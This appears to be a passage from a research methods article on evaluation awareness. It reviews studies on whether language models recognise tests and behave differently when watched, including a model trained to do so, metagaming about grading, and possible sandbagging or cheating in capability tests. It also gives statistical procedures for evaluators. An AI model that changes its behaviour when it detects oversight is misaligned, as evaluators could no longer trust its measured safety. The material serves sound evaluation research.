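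Whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test is a third question, and only a comparison of behaviour can answer it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness and its effects across 37 open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79), so a high recognition score does not by itself indicate a large change in behaviour.

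### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, all with answers from GPT-5.2. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Other graders searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

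| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's verdict is "test" | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

For the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own traffic. There is one comparable figure for a forecast from an older model's traffic. GPT-5.4 was forecast to state awareness in 2.7 of 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 2.2. That forecast is based on about five cases.

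The detector's near-perfect score on tests does not show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in them. The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model can notice that a problem comes from a mathematics competition and still solve it as usual. The detector also had the finished transcript and a direct question about it, while the model doing the task had neither. In the capability tests, the graders found no statements of awareness, although the detector labelled nearly every run as a test.

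Williams and colleagues also had graders judge whether awareness of being tested had influenced the model's decisions. They saw more influence in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is closer to evidence of changed behaviour, but it depends on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and it doesn't compare what the tested model did when it recognised a test with what it did when it didn't.

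### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Hua and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Kaplan, they trained a model to do this, then altered its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they trained the model to behave this way, their result doesn't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary models.

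*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) provides contrary evidence. According to Kaplan's summary, reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. That finding concerns stated awareness, but a model may also recognise a test and act on that without saying so.

Telling a model that it is being tested changes its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages, with different notes before the requests. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points, and for harmless ones by 3.9. An unannounced test may have a smaller effect, because the models would have to recognise it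 themselves.

The note may also have worked as a warning. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when the prompt instead described the situation as real. These opposite statements had nearly the same effect, so test recognition alone cannot explain the drop.

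Garg and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing two notes, each telling the model that its responses were logged. The note that also mentioned a review by an AI safety team produced 4.6 points more refusals than the other (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). But that note mentioned compliance with usage policies too, which could remind a model of the rules whether or not it suspects a test.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B complied with more harmful requests when Nayan and colleagues pushed its activations towards "evaluation", and with fewer when they pushed them towards "deployment". The shifts reached 7.5 points, and random changes of the same kind did not reproduce them.

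Kaplan checked whether test recognition could explain the results of the fine-tuning study. Two grading models rated the questions at about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. Across the 30 self-interest questions, this rating had almost no correlation with how much fine-tuning changed the answers. However, with 30 questions, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero is about −0.36 to 0.36, and any correlation would be hard to detect because nearly all the questions looked like tests.

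Kaplan also counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned testing. The unmodified Qwen model's reasoning did so on 11% to 15% of questions, as did that of the versions fine-tuned on medical advice. The figure rose to 75% when 100 harmful example answers preceded each question, but the answers hardly changed. This agrees with Knecht and colleagues' finding about stated awareness. Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison, so the check cannot rule out that the models behave differently outside tests. It also cannot rule out that a model hides a change on purpose, because Kaplan did not test one that does.

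### A procedure for evaluators

The evidence does not support a standard correction, so testers have to measure the effect for their own models and tests:

1. Measure how often each model recognises the test, and how often it mistakes real conversations for tests.
2. Write each test case in a realistic and an artificial version that make the same request, and compare the model's behaviour on the two.
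3. Report failure rates separately for recognised and unrecognised cases, as well as the overall rate.
4. State which way recognition probably biases the result, and on what evidence.

For the first step, the detector's questions and the choice of transcripts both matter. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could work little better than chance for another, so they chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. They also had six models judge one another's transcripts. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages in each conversation did not remove the difference. The real conversations should therefore come from the model under test or a closely related model, because the detector may otherwise respond to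 writing style.

Realistic versions are harder to write than they seem. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), both people and models found prompts built from templates less natural than real ones. The models agreed with each other much more than the people did. For requests about opinions, the models ranked model-written prompts above real ones. A tester who lets a model choose the most realistic prompts may therefore get prompts that don't resemble what people write.

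The two versions should differ as little as possible in anything except realism. A null test, which compares identical prompts, shows how much of any gap is noise. In Nayan and colleagues' control with harmless requests, compliance differed between identical prompts by only 0.14 points on average.

If the model recognises both versions as tests, similar results are no reassurance. In an invented example, a detector flags 95% of the artificial versions and 60% of the realistic ones, and the model fails 2 points less often on the artificial versions. If the rewriting affects failures only through recognition, each recognised case lowers the chance of failure by

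$$\frac{2}{0.95 - 0.60} = 5.7 \text{ points}$$

If the detector flags 5% of real conversations, the artificial test understates the failure rate in use by about 0.90 × 5.7 = 5.1 points, much more than the 2 points the tester observed. This estimate is fragile because a small change in the observed difference changes it a lot, and because rewriting a request can also make it clearer or harder.

Recognising a test can make a model look safer or less safe. Testers often assume it looks safer, for example because it refuses more harmful requests, but Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. In a capability test, it may deliberately do badly or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. Testers should therefore state which way recognition shifts the results for each behaviour, and leave the direction open if the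 matched versions show no clear difference.

### Why testers should not drop recognised cases

Discarding every case in which the model recognised the test leaves a different mix of prompts, because recognition depends on the prompt. Suppose that recognising a test has no effect on model A's behaviour, and that half of the test prompts are blatant requests for something dangerous and half are ambiguous.

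| | Failure rate | Recognised as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant requests | 2% | 90% |
| Ambiguous requests | 10% | 30% |

The failure rate is 6% overall, 4% among recognised cases and 9% among unrecognised cases. The unrecognised rate is higher because seven eighths of those cases are ambiguous. A tester who dropped the recognised cases would therefore overstate the overall failure rate by half. If model B had the same failure rates but recognised none of the cases, the tester would drop nothing and report 6%, so B would seem safer than A.

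Recognition also does not cause the 5-point gap between recognised and unrecognised cases. Testers should compare the two within each kind of prompt, where the gap in this example disappears. In real tests, prompts of the same kind vary more, so the unrecognised ones may still be harder than the recognised ones.

If a test is highly recognisable, removing the flagged runs may leave almost nothing to analyse. If the detector flags 98.9% of 1,000 runs, 11 remain. Dropping only the runs in which the model mentions a test preserves more data, but it keeps those in which the model recognises the test without saying so, and these are probably much more common. Sometimes the data can't support a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

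### When the bias cancels between two models

A comparison of two models can survive recognition if it shifts both results equally. Let $f$ be a model's failure rate when it does not recognise a test, $h$ the share of test cases it recognises, and $e$ the average number of points by which recognition lowers its failure rate on those cases. The measured rate is $m = f - he$, so

$$m_B - m_A = (f_B - f_A) - (h_B e_B - h_A e_A)$$

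The last bracket is zero only if recognition lowers both measured rates by the same number of points. Suppose both models fail 10% of the time in use, and recognition lowers the rate by 5 points on the test cases a model recognises. If A recognises 40% of the test cases and B recognises 90%, their measured rates are 8% and 5.5%, and B looks better only because it recognises more of the cases.

Closely related models can differ in which prompts they recognise as tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that the reasoning and ordinary versions of one Qwen3 model classified 86 of 240 prompts differently. Fine-tuning can also change how often a model thinks about tests. After training on risky financial advice, Kaplan's Qwen model mentioned testing on 34% of questions. In Li and colleagues' results, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI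 and Google was that company's best at recognising tests. If recognising a test makes models more cautious, tests will tend to exaggerate the improvement between generations.

An unequal bias can also hide a real difference. In Garg and colleagues' study, the models refused harmful requests less often in the Indian languages than in English when no test was announced. Announcing a safety test raised refusals by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the two to about the same level. A tester who used only the announced version would have missed the gap.

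Testers can use the matched versions to check for unequal effects with difference-in-differences, subtracting the models' gap on the realistic prompts from their gap on the artificial ones. If each gap comes from 400 prompts and has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the two gaps are roughly independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. An unequal effect would have to be about 5 points for testers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so they would probably miss the 2.5-point bias in the example.
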